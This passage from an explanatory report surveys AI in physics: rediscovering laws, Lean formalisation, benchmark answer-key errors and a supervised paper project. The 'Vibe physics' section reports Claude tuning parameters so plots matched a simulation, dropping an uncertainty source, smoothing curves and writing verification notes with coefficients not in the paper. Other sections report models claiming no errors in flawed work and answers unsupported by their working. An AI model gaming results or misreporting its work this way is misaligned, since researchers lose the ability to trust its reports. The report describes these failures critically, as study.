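Many of the failures came from applying real-world physics. In four of its five tries at the first world, Gemini reverted to Newton's F = ma. In the shrinking world, none of the models' 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because a model assumed energy was shrinking and worked out everything else from that. A swing of 20 cm should shrink to 7.3 cm after 100 seconds in this world. If its energy were losing 1% a second instead, the swing would still be 12.1 cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing. In at least two-thirds of the tries that contained an error,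 the model reviewed its own work and reported no errors.

Scores on tests like these have since risen quickly with newer models. GPT-6 scored 72 out of 100 for recovering the structure of Huang and colleagues' altered laws, compared with 58 for GPT-5.5.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A study of planetary orbits shows the gap between prediction and explanation most clearly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan trained neural networks on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks became very good at predicting where a planet would go next.

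A network can do this without containing anything like a law of gravity, so Vafa and colleagues tested what it had learned. They gave it a small amount of data on a related task, such as working out the force on a planet, and looked at how it generalised to new cases. If it had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, the new task should have been easy. But when they used symbolic regression to turn its answers into a formula, they got a meaningless combination of masses and distances. According to Science and Technology Daily, the network produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

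In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a neural network to recover Newton's law of gravity from thirty years of data on the real Sun, planets and major moons. The network had to estimate the masses as well as the force. But the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. That left the task of finding how the force depends on mass and distance, much as with Eureqa.

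These results show that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient to establish that a network has found such a law, because a collection of local rules of thumb can also predict accurately. Held-back data from the same kind of planetary system would not have exposed the problem. Vafa and colleagues found it by changing the task, and they could recognise the wrong force laws because they already knew the right one. The results do not rule out a network finding such laws by itself.

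### Formulas that must also follow from theory

Another way to reject a formula that merely fits the data is to require a derivation. Cornelio and colleagues describe two systems that do this. AI-Descartes finds candidate formulas in data and then uses theorem-proving software to check whether they follow from a list of background axioms. AI-Hilbert uses the data and the axioms together from the start, so it considers only formulas that are consistent with both.

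Kepler's law shows how this kind of check works. Suppose the axioms are Newton's law of gravity and the rule for circular motion around a Sun that stays still, with F for the force:

Fa² − GMm = 0

FP² − 4π²ma = 0

Multiplying the first equation by P² and the second by a², then subtracting the second from the first, cancels the terms with F. This leaves 4π²ma³ − GMmP² = 0, so P² = 4π²a³/(GM). The multipliers P² and a² are a certificate, like those in the conformal bootstrap, that anyone can check without repeating the search.

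The derivation is valid, but the formula is still 0.1% off for Jupiter because one of the axioms is that the Sun stays still. If we let the Sun and planet both circle their common centre of mass, the second equation becomes FP²(M + m) − 4π²mMa = 0, and the same method gives the full formula with M + m. We can use the axioms and the data to catch different mistakes. A derivation would never give the exponent 1.4997, and precise data on Jupiter would show that something is wrong with the axioms.

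Cornelio and colleagues say that both systems apply only to particular kinds of problem in the physical sciences. A really new law might also contradict the accepted axioms, as general relativity contradicted Newton's. A system that required every law to be derived from the accepted axioms would then reject it.

### Where the answer key comes from

It takes seconds to see that a program has rediscovered Kepler's law, but only because earlier scientists spent years establishing it. Kepler relied on about twenty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. Astronomers have since confirmed the law on planets Kepler did not know about, and Newton's theory explains why it works and where it fails. The program's result can therefore be checked against a known answer. The invented worlds also have known answers, because the researchers wrote their laws.

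A successful rediscovery is evidence about the method. If a system often finds hidden laws that it could not have memorised, its proposals in similar problems deserve more trust. But this doesn't make a proposal about an unknown law easy to check, because it can't be scored against a known answer as a rediscovery can.

Huang and colleagues measured part of the difference by having GPT-5.4-mini attempt each of the real-data problems many times and then choose the best of its own formulas without seeing the scores. When they raised the number of attempts from 5 to 20, the best available formula improved by about 5 points out of 100 on either measure, but the one the model chose improved by less than 2. Without the answer key, the model often failed to recognise its better formulas. When it chose among five, 60% of the time it passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice on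 both measures and better on at least one.

Miles Cranmer and colleagues faced this situation in 2020, when they found a new formula for how concentrated dark matter is at a halo, a clump of dark matter inside which galaxies form. They trained a neural network on a detailed simulation of the universe to predict this concentration from the masses and positions of neighbouring halos. They then used symbolic regression to turn the parts of the network into a formula.

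Nobody had a correct formula to compare this one with, but the researchers could test it on halos unlike those used in the search, where it predicted better than the network it came from. This is good evidence that the formula captures a real pattern in the simulation, and it was easy to get. But a different formula might pass the same test, and no accepted theory gives a reason to prefer this one. The halos were also simulated, so even a perfect fit would not show that real dark matter behaves this way. Astronomers would have to check that by measuring real halos, which they can't generate on demand as they can simulated ones.

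### Could an AI with the knowledge of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder rediscovery at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The idea is to train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests using other great breakthroughs in the same way. Grading the answer would be fairly easy today because physicists know the theory and have tested it for a century, whereas in 1915 they had little evidence for it besides Mercury's orbit.

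Building a system that doesn't already know the answer is much harder. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern language model to ignore everything after 1911 does not reliably work. Developers therefore have to train new models on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 and described to it experiments that classical physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, and often it only imitated the style of old physics books. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a starting point for general relativity.

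Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, Talkie, in April 2026. According to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026), it has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1931. Talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so some later material had evidently leaked into its training data. This can happen when a scanned book has the wrong date. The software that reads the scans can also cause leaks, and *Time Machine Experiments* explains that Talkie's developers avoided modern AI for this job because it can insert present-day facts into old text.

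Developers can look for leaks by asking the model about events after the cutoff. But *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that a wrong answer is reassuring only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, since a weak model will get both wrong. Such a test could also miss the leak that matters most here, because a single passage about curved spacetime might reveal the main idea of general relativity without helping the model name any later event.

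There is also very little old text to train on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, while the leading modern models are trained on trillions. *Introducing talkie* describes plans for a successor at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. If a model this weak failed to find general relativity, we would learn almost nothing about what a 2026 model could do with the same knowledge. People would suspect that any success came from later text leaking into the training data.

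Even a perfect 1911 model would need someone or something to choose the question. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to arrive at general relativity by finding patterns, so he had to come up with new assumptions before he could work out their consequences. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences but not come up with the assumptions. Hla's experiment also left out much of that first step. Physics had many open problems by 1900, and Hla gave the model the ones he knew had turned out to matter. The documentation for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes training it specifically to reason about why such experiments contradict the old physics.

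Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested whether models can find the question themselves. They put twelve models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where the models could push objects and build instruments. The researchers changed one law of physics in 14 of the 15 rooms, but didn't tell the models this or give them a task. GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did.

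In one room, a force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for a while. GPT-6-Astra noticed the ball unexpectedly start moving again, put off its planned experiment, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Some models also reported nonexistent anomalies in the one room with ordinary physics, where the judges rejected 36% of the reports for claiming an altered law or giving an explanation that the experiments did not support.

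## Can proof software check physics as it checks mathematics?

A proof assistant such as Lean can check arguments far longer than the derivation of Kepler's law, and mathematicians now use it on proofs that nobody could read in full. Physicists use it much less. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) says theoretical physics is not formalised enough for AI systems to rely on Lean for feedback. It quotes an anonymous physicist who describes the field as "mathematics without proofs, and physics without experiments."

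Before Lean can check a claim about physics, someone has to define every quantity exactly, list the assumptions, and write a formal statement that matches what physicists mean by the claim. The last step can go wrong even in a first-year problem.

### A weight on a spring

Suppose we want to prove that a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring keeps the same energy. Let x be its distance from the resting position, v its velocity and a its acceleration. We define the energy as

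E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. We assume Newton's second law, and also Hooke's law, which says that the spring pulls back with a force of −kx. Together they give ma = −kx. The energy changes at the rate mva + kxv, which equals v(ma + kx). The bracket is zero by assumption, so the energy never changes.

Lean can check this calculation, but not whether a real spring obeys Hooke's law, and an overstretched one doesn't.

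The most obvious translation into Lean is false. Lean's library gives every function a derivative at every point, using zero wherever no true derivative exists. Suppose someone hits the weight just as it passes its resting position, so that it starts swinging twice as far. The velocity jumps at that instant, so in Lean both the velocity and the acceleration are zero there. Since x is also zero, ma = −kx becomes 0 = 0. The equation therefore holds at every moment, even though the energy has quadrupled. To make the theorem true, we have to assume that the motion is smooth.

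We would notice this mistake because every attempt at a proof would fail. The opposite mistake, assuming too much, is harder to notice because Lean will accept the theorem even though it is weaker than we think.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) leaves it to scientific judgment whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics and whether the assumptions suit the real system.

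Approximations cause further trouble. The force on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, but textbooks replace the sine with the angle itself, which gives the same equation as the spring. At 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), this changes the force by less than 0.2%. But a pendulum released from that angle takes about 0.06% longer per cycle than this approximation predicts, so after 800 cycles the prediction is off by half a cycle. A formal theorem must specify which quantity is approximately right, how closely and for how long.

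Physicists often use an approximation without proving how large its error can be. In quantum field theory they usually have no choice, because they add up the first few loop orders and have no proven limit on the size of the rest. Lean can check that they added the terms correctly, but this doesn't show how close the total is to the exact answer.

### Starting in the middle

Physics can be formalised before physicists agree on a list of axioms. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, explains that contributors to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, work much as physicists do when writing papers. They choose a suitable starting point and derive what follows from it. Someone else can later derive the starting point from something more fundamental.

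Physlib, formed by merging the libraries PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo, covers basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Yu notes that it includes some of the anomaly conditions. A Lean proof that the Standard Model's hypercharges satisfy these conditions shows that the fractions add up to zero. The proof assumes the hypercharge values and the physical argument that the sums must vanish. In *Physics as Code* (2026), Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith add reusable definitions and lemmas for building SU(5) unified theories.

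Physlib's contributors normally write physical assumptions into the theorem itself, as "if" conditions. If those assumptions contradict each other, the theorem applies to nothing, but the rest of the library is unaffected. Lean also lets users declare an assumption as an axiom that any later proof can use. This is riskier because two incompatible axioms would make every statement provable, including false ones.

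### An error in a standard reference

In the Standard Model, the Higgs field has a form called a doublet. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second doublet. A formula called the potential gives the energy for each value of the two fields. Physicists call the potential stable only if it can't fall without limit, because otherwise there would be no lowest-energy state. A 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel became a standard reference on how to tell whether the potential is stable.

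The potential has the form

V = rJ₂ + r²J₄

where r is the overall size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their "direction", meaning how the two fields compare with each other. The 2006 paper used the condition that, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This sounds right, because V then has a lowest value along each direction.

But the lowest values can fall without limit as the direction changes. Tooby-Smith's counterexample uses a family of directions, labelled by an angle s, with J₂ = −sin s and J₄ = (1 − cos s)². The lowest value of V along each one is −¼cot²(s/2), which is about −100 when s is 0.1 and −10,000 when s is 0.01. When s is 0, J₂ and J₄ are both 0, so V is 0. The potential therefore satisfies the condition in every direction but has no lowest value overall.

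Tooby-Smith proved all this in Lean, along with a correct condition that requires a single limit to work for every direction. Tooby-Smith doesn't expect the mistake to have damaged much of the later work, because it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists test only the J₄ part.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics research paper to be found through formalisation. The paper was also one of the first in physics that anyone tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith had picked it because it looked easy and likely to be right. One case isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that a false theorem can survive for twenty years in a widely cited paper, even when the mathematics is fairly elementary.

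### Defining a quantum field theory

The Higgs potential is ordinary algebra, but quantum field theory is much harder to formalise because physicists often work without an exact definition of the theory. They typically write it as a path integral, a sum over every possible configuration of the fields. The usual notation relies on a uniform measure, which would give all configurations equal weight, but no such measure exists in infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians instead list the properties a quantum field theory must have, then try to construct something that has them.

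Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, did this in Lean for the free bosonic field, whose particles never interact. They constructed a probability distribution over field configurations in a four-dimensional space where time is treated like another direction of space. They then proved that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. One requires that shifting or rotating the space leave the distribution unchanged. Another, reflection positivity, is needed to avoid negative probabilities when physicists translate the theory back into ordinary time. That translation relies on a separate theorem, which the group listed as a next goal.

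The first version assumed three standard mathematical theorems. The group and other Lean users have since proved two of them and removed the need for the third, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

The group found several times that its definitions were wrong, including its first versions of the axioms. It had defined the field's correlations with an integral that physicists use widely. A mathematician who joined the project noticed that the integral doesn't converge absolutely, so its value can depend on the order in which one adds the pieces. Lean could have interpreted it as zero in some settings. The group replaced it with a safer formula and began testing definitions more systematically.

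The difficulty lies in interacting theories. Mathematicians have constructed some in two and three dimensions. In four, they have proved that the simplest candidate, a single field that interacts with itself, becomes a free field when defined at every scale. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to remain interacting. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to construct it in four dimensions and prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

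### Is it Yang–Mills theory?

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics and a grand unified theory that would describe the Standard Model at very small scales. It adds that OpenAI had answered only half of the question, since the mass gap remains unproved. A Lean project described in Reservoir's *lgt* had completed a proof of a mass gap in May, but for a version of the theory on a grid where the force is very strong. Physicists have to shrink the grid spacing to zero to reach the continuous theory, and the force on the grid becomes weak as they do.

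OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five specialists chaired by the physicist David Gross. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones. By 25 November they had finished with the first submission. They then reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

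Such tests matter because the free field also satisfies the general axioms, so a proof that some theory satisfies them would not be enough. A computer can determine whether the proof is valid, so the committee concluded that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result on the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib, within a day. The Yang–Mills check took up to a month, which is still very quick for a problem open for decades, and it needed some of the few people qualified to do it. The committee has released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

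### Formalising an argument without a proof

Many accepted results in physics have no proof. In 1994, for example, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory. They argued from symmetry, duality and the points where certain particles become massless. Physicists trust the answer largely because calculations by different methods agree with it. Mathematicians have proved that two of the methods give the same formula, but not that the formula describes the theory.

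*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) turns the argument for two colours into a theorem conditional on eight physical postulates, labelled H0 to H7. Lean has checked that these postulates leave only one possible answer for how the strength of the force varies, apart from relabelling which charges count as electric and which as magnetic. The formalisation also assumes five textbook theorems of mathematics, and a Lean command lists which of them each result uses.

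It was hard to write postulates that ruled anything out. H6 says that certain quantum corrections form a series:

c₁(a)Λ⁴ + c₂(a)Λ⁸ + ⋯

Here Λ is a fixed energy scale and a is a variable of the theory. In Douglas's first version, the coefficients could be any well-behaved functions, so c₁ could account for any correction by itself, with every other coefficient zero. This made the postulate true of any theory, and Lean accepted it. Douglas fixed the problem by requiring each coefficient to scale as a particular power of a.

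H5 had the opposite fault. It followed a common textbook phrase about the theory's symmetry, and for two colours it required a symmetry that must be applied four times to return to the start. The actual symmetry changes u to −u and returns after two applications, so the postulate was false for the theory it was supposed to describe.

Douglas tested the formal statements with 278 numerical checks, accurate to 30 or 40 digits, and with reviews by several AI models. One set of proposed mathematical axioms passed 62 of these checks, but a reviewing model still found three gaps in what the axioms stated. Passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient, as it is for a proposed duality. Lean can decisively check the steps from the postulates to the conclusion, but physicists still judge the postulates by whether different lines of evidence agree.

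### The Jaffe–Quinn debate

Mathematicians argued about this kind of work long before AI could contribute. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe, who co-developed the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, and Frank Quinn published an essay on speculative mathematics, much of it inspired by physics. Witten had won a Fields Medal in 1990, partly for results he reached with path integrals that had no rigorous definition.

Jaffe and Quinn called such work "theoretical mathematics". They compared proof in mathematics to experiment in physics, because both show which speculations are right. They worried that unproved claims would mislead later researchers, and that nobody would do the hard work of proving a result if whoever guessed it already had the credit. They asked authors to label conjectures clearly, and wanted much of the credit kept for those who proved them.

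More than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, including Witten, replied the next year. Michael Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found the essay too authoritarian and thought new fields needed more freedom early on. Saunders Mac Lane answered that mathematics rests on proof and does not need to copy physics.

William Thurston, whose own work the essay had criticised, thought it addressed the wrong question. He saw mathematicians' job as helping people understand mathematics, and proofs as only one way of doing it. He recalled once proving results about foliations, which are ways of slicing up a space, so quickly that other people left the field. He thought they had needed his way of thinking more than his theorems.

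Lean makes it much easier to label results as Jaffe and Quinn wanted. A formal theorem's assumptions are explicit, so a conjecture can't pass for a proved result unless someone misstates it. The dispute about credit continues. Jaffe sits on the Yang–Mills committee, which complained that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Thurston's objection also still applies, because physicists can build very little on a Lean certificate for a proof that nobody understands.

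Atiyah's point may matter most for physics. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues suggest that informal reasoning helps physicists find new frameworks, because it lets them explore an idea before they know how to define it. If physicists had needed to formalise everything first, they might never have found the Seiberg–Witten solution.

### If AI makes formalisation cheap

Formalising a page of a textbook has historically taken about a week, so most physicists had little reason to do it. AI has changed this quickly. When Douglas, Hoback and colleagues started in July 2025, they struggled to get AI systems to prove anything substantial. In February 2026, Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, a standard result in analysis, almost by itself in two days.

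If formalisation took less work, it would help with two kinds of mistake. The first is a slip in a calculation. Three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October have been retracted because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code. But the long algebraic calculations common in physics are awkward to write in Lean. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues would rather have algebra software do them and pass Lean a certificate to check.

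The second is a hidden assumption, which Douglas considers the typical error in AI-generated physics. The model presents an invented premise as if it had derived it. In Lean, the model has to prove the premise or state it openly.

Definitions remain the weak point. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is better at proving statements than at choosing the right definitions, partly because Lean can't detect when a model has defined the wrong thing. AI systems also produce formal code much faster than people can review it, so people have checked almost none of the definitions in some large collections.

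One remedy is to test each definition by proving something familiar from it. For the spring, we could prove that a weight released from rest returns to its starting point after 2π√(m/k) seconds. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues found that a single test like this was usually enough to expose a hidden mistake. AI can easily write many such tests. But a wrong definition could still pass them, so Lean's guarantee is only as good as the tests.

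None of this would make the postulates true of nature. Pure Yang–Mills theory contains gluons but no quarks or electrons, so a proof that it exists mathematically would be about a world unlike ours. The grand unified theory in OpenAI's announcement is meant to be closer to the real world, but a proof that it makes mathematical sense wouldn't show that it describes nature.

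## How reliable are AI calculations in physics, and who catches the errors?

Physicists write very few of their calculations in Lean. Someone who asks an AI system for the rate of a particle decay gets a number or a formula with some working, and has to decide whether to believe it. By late 2026 the best systems are usually right when the question is precise. The mistakes they still make can be hard to find, and people have often blamed the models for mistakes in the tests themselves.

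### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra and colleagues released the TheoPhysEval problems in October 2026. They had asked specialists for questions from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers. They could get the new answer by adjusting their own work, but anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring specialty much longer. The answers are new and a few might be publishable, but none would be a breakthrough.

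One problem asks for the Page time of a certain black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out of it. The problem is set in four spacetime dimensions, but the published calculation is for five. The new equations have no exact solution and are ill-behaved at their end points, so a solver has to combine algebra with a numerical program. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

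Physicists would normally give many of these answers as formulas, but Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers. The same formula can be written in different ways, so a grader would have to recognise, for example, that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal. A language model could do the comparison, but it might make mistakes. If the question sets P to 10, both formulas give 1.361, and a simple program can compare the numbers.

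A numerical answer tests a formula only at the chosen values. One problem concerns axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into light inside a material, and requires the conversion rate at two axion masses. One mass is above the energy at which the material responds most strongly and the other is below it, so a formula that works on only one side would fail.

Each of the five agents Chandra and colleagues tested was a language model with software that let it write and run programs. The agents tried every problem once with web search and once without:

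| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

The costs are at list prices. GPT-6-Astra's comes to about $2.30 a problem.

Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas that appear only in research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. Searching also caused some errors. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question, a mistake it did not make without web search.

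Small differences between these scores mean little, because each agent ran only once in each setting. If we treat the 50 problems as a sample from a larger set of similar problems, a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. GLM 5.3 did worse with web search largely because it got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread to the rest.

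With web search, GPT-6-Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. It is partly a puzzle, because the intended solution stretches the meaning of some words in the question.

### When the answer key is wrong

At first GPT-6-Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists who had written them, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that GPT-6-Astra had answered all of these problems correctly.

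An answer key can therefore be wrong, even when it comes from an expert who chose the problem. Here the disagreement gave people a reason to recheck the answer. If the model had made the same mistake as the expert, its answer would have been marked correct, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. This could happen more easily if the expert had used AI to work out the solution, as some contributors did.

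Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Yale, found the same trouble on a much larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*. They examined six widely used sets of physics problems. From four of them, they collected 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students reviewed each case and found that the model had made a real error in only 12. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer.

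Some of the faults were very simple. One question, about the tension in a rope tied around three balls, had the official answer √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the grading program gave it no credit. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. A third, from a broad collection of expert-written questions called Humanity's Last Exam, asked for (1 − cos α)/(1 − cos β), where α and β are the angles between certain stars. The official answer was −√2, but neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so a glance at the sign would have caught the mistake. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

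Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions and tested GPT-5.6-Sol again with a better grader. The scores are averages over several attempts:

| Problem set | Questions kept | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
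| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The figure of 12 in 250 does not mean that the model makes mistakes 5% of the time. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it still failed about a fifth of its attempts. For that set and PHYBench, the reviewers saw only questions that the model had apparently failed five times in a row. This selection favoured faulty questions, because a random slip will often disappear on a second try, but with a wrong answer key the right answer is marked wrong every time. In the four sets behind the 250 cases, the students also didn't review answers that the grader had accepted, so the figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers passed.

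Two reviewers looked at 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those disagreements, only one reviewer thought the model was at fault. A third reviewer decided each case. Even if all 22 had gone against the model, it would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures.

CritPt, pronounced "critical point", shows how much a faulty test can distort estimates of AI's reliability in physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, which resemble a graduate student's first research project. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In late 2025, when the test was new, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 9.1%. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 35.7%, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a page run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis.

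Models appear to be improving rapidly but still failing almost two-thirds of the challenges, though some of those failures may be due to faults in the challenges themselves. Specialists worked through 56 of the challenges for Ansari and colleagues and found faults in 21. One challenge required the energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two common conventions it used for the spins, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialists repaired 19 of the 21 and dropped the other two. GPT-5.6-Sol, an older model than Claude Fable 5.2, scored 87.5% on the remaining 54.

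The original and corrected CritPt scores are not strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis tests models without agent software, while Ansari and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools. They also compared its answers with solutions their own specialists had derived, because the official ones are secret. With these changes, the model scored 82.6% before anyone had repaired a question, so the wording of the questions explains little of the gap. Tools don't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without them in the corrected test. In a separate review by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 similarly scored 88.4% after experts had corrected 31 of the problem statements.

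CritPt's developers have since released a second version with 70 problems. Artificial Analysis now uses a harder subset of 40 of them in its overall index of AI ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Right answers with the wrong working

Marking only the final answer also misses mistakes that don't affect it. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 quantum field theory problems, ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Twelve models got more than 95% right, and GPT-6.1-Sol got all 75 right.

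Liu and colleagues asked for formulas, so they had to decide when two formulas were equal. They first used SymPy, a free algebra program, and passed any answer it could not match to Claude Opus 5. SymPy matched only 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, so that model's perfect score depends on another language model's grading for about 24 of the 75 problems. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the 39 models tested, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

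The weaker models often applied the wrong physics. Stronger ones more often lost a factor of 2 or gave a familiar textbook answer to a slightly different question. Kimi K3 correctly derived an expression for a charge, then multiplied it by an extra factor to match the usual convention, although the question had specified a different convention. A few failures had nothing to do with physics. Claude Sonnet 5 found both solutions to one problem but lost the mark because it didn't follow the instruction to put them in a box.

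Claude Opus 5 also judged whether the written working supported each correct answer. On average across the 39 models, it did not in 7.2% of cases. One of these answers came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had to find the central charge of a theory with an adjustable number λ. Its working contained the expression

λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1)

which is the square of λ − (λ − 1), and so always equals 1. This would make the central charge 2 for every λ. The model instead gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, after mentioning "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". It had probably remembered the answer.

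As with the rediscovery of known laws, success from memory is weak evidence of how a model would do on a new problem. Unsupported answers like this were much rarer in the strongest models and almost absent in several of them, while Meta's Llama models gave them at rates of roughly 20% to 40%.

### A paper in 110 drafts

A research paper contains many connected calculations, and nobody has the answer in advance. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who specialises in quantum field theory, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on such a paper from start to finish. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had it do a calculation that he thought would suit a second-year graduate student. He gave it only written instructions, never edited its files and never showed it his own calculations.

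The problem concerned collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists summarise the shape of the resulting spray of particles with a number called the C-parameter, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. The prediction has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, at one value where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction there. He chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and so could check Claude's work.

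Claude, with help from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, divided the project into 102 tasks. By the end of the third day it had done 65 of them and written a 20-page draft. The equations looked reasonable, and the curves agreed with a computer simulation. But when Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

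A later plot had the same fault. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band for the prediction, using a standard recipe that combines three sources of uncertainty. Claude left out one source as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.

The worst mistake was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything else in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without making the necessary changes. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the problem immediately. It took him hours to confirm what was wrong. He then told Claude in two sentences to derive the faulty part from first principles, and it succeeded.

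The plot in the published paper looks similar to the one Claude had faked. A reader who saw only the two plots could not have told which one came from a correct calculation.

Schwartz and Claude exchanged 51,248 messages over 270 sessions and produced 110 drafts. The simulations used about 40 hours of computing, and Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. This is a single case, the time estimates are his own, and his account appeared on the website of the company that makes Claude. But its description of the errors is unflattering enough to be believable. The model he used, Claude Opus 4.5, is now a year old, and today's best models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

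### Ways to catch a mistake

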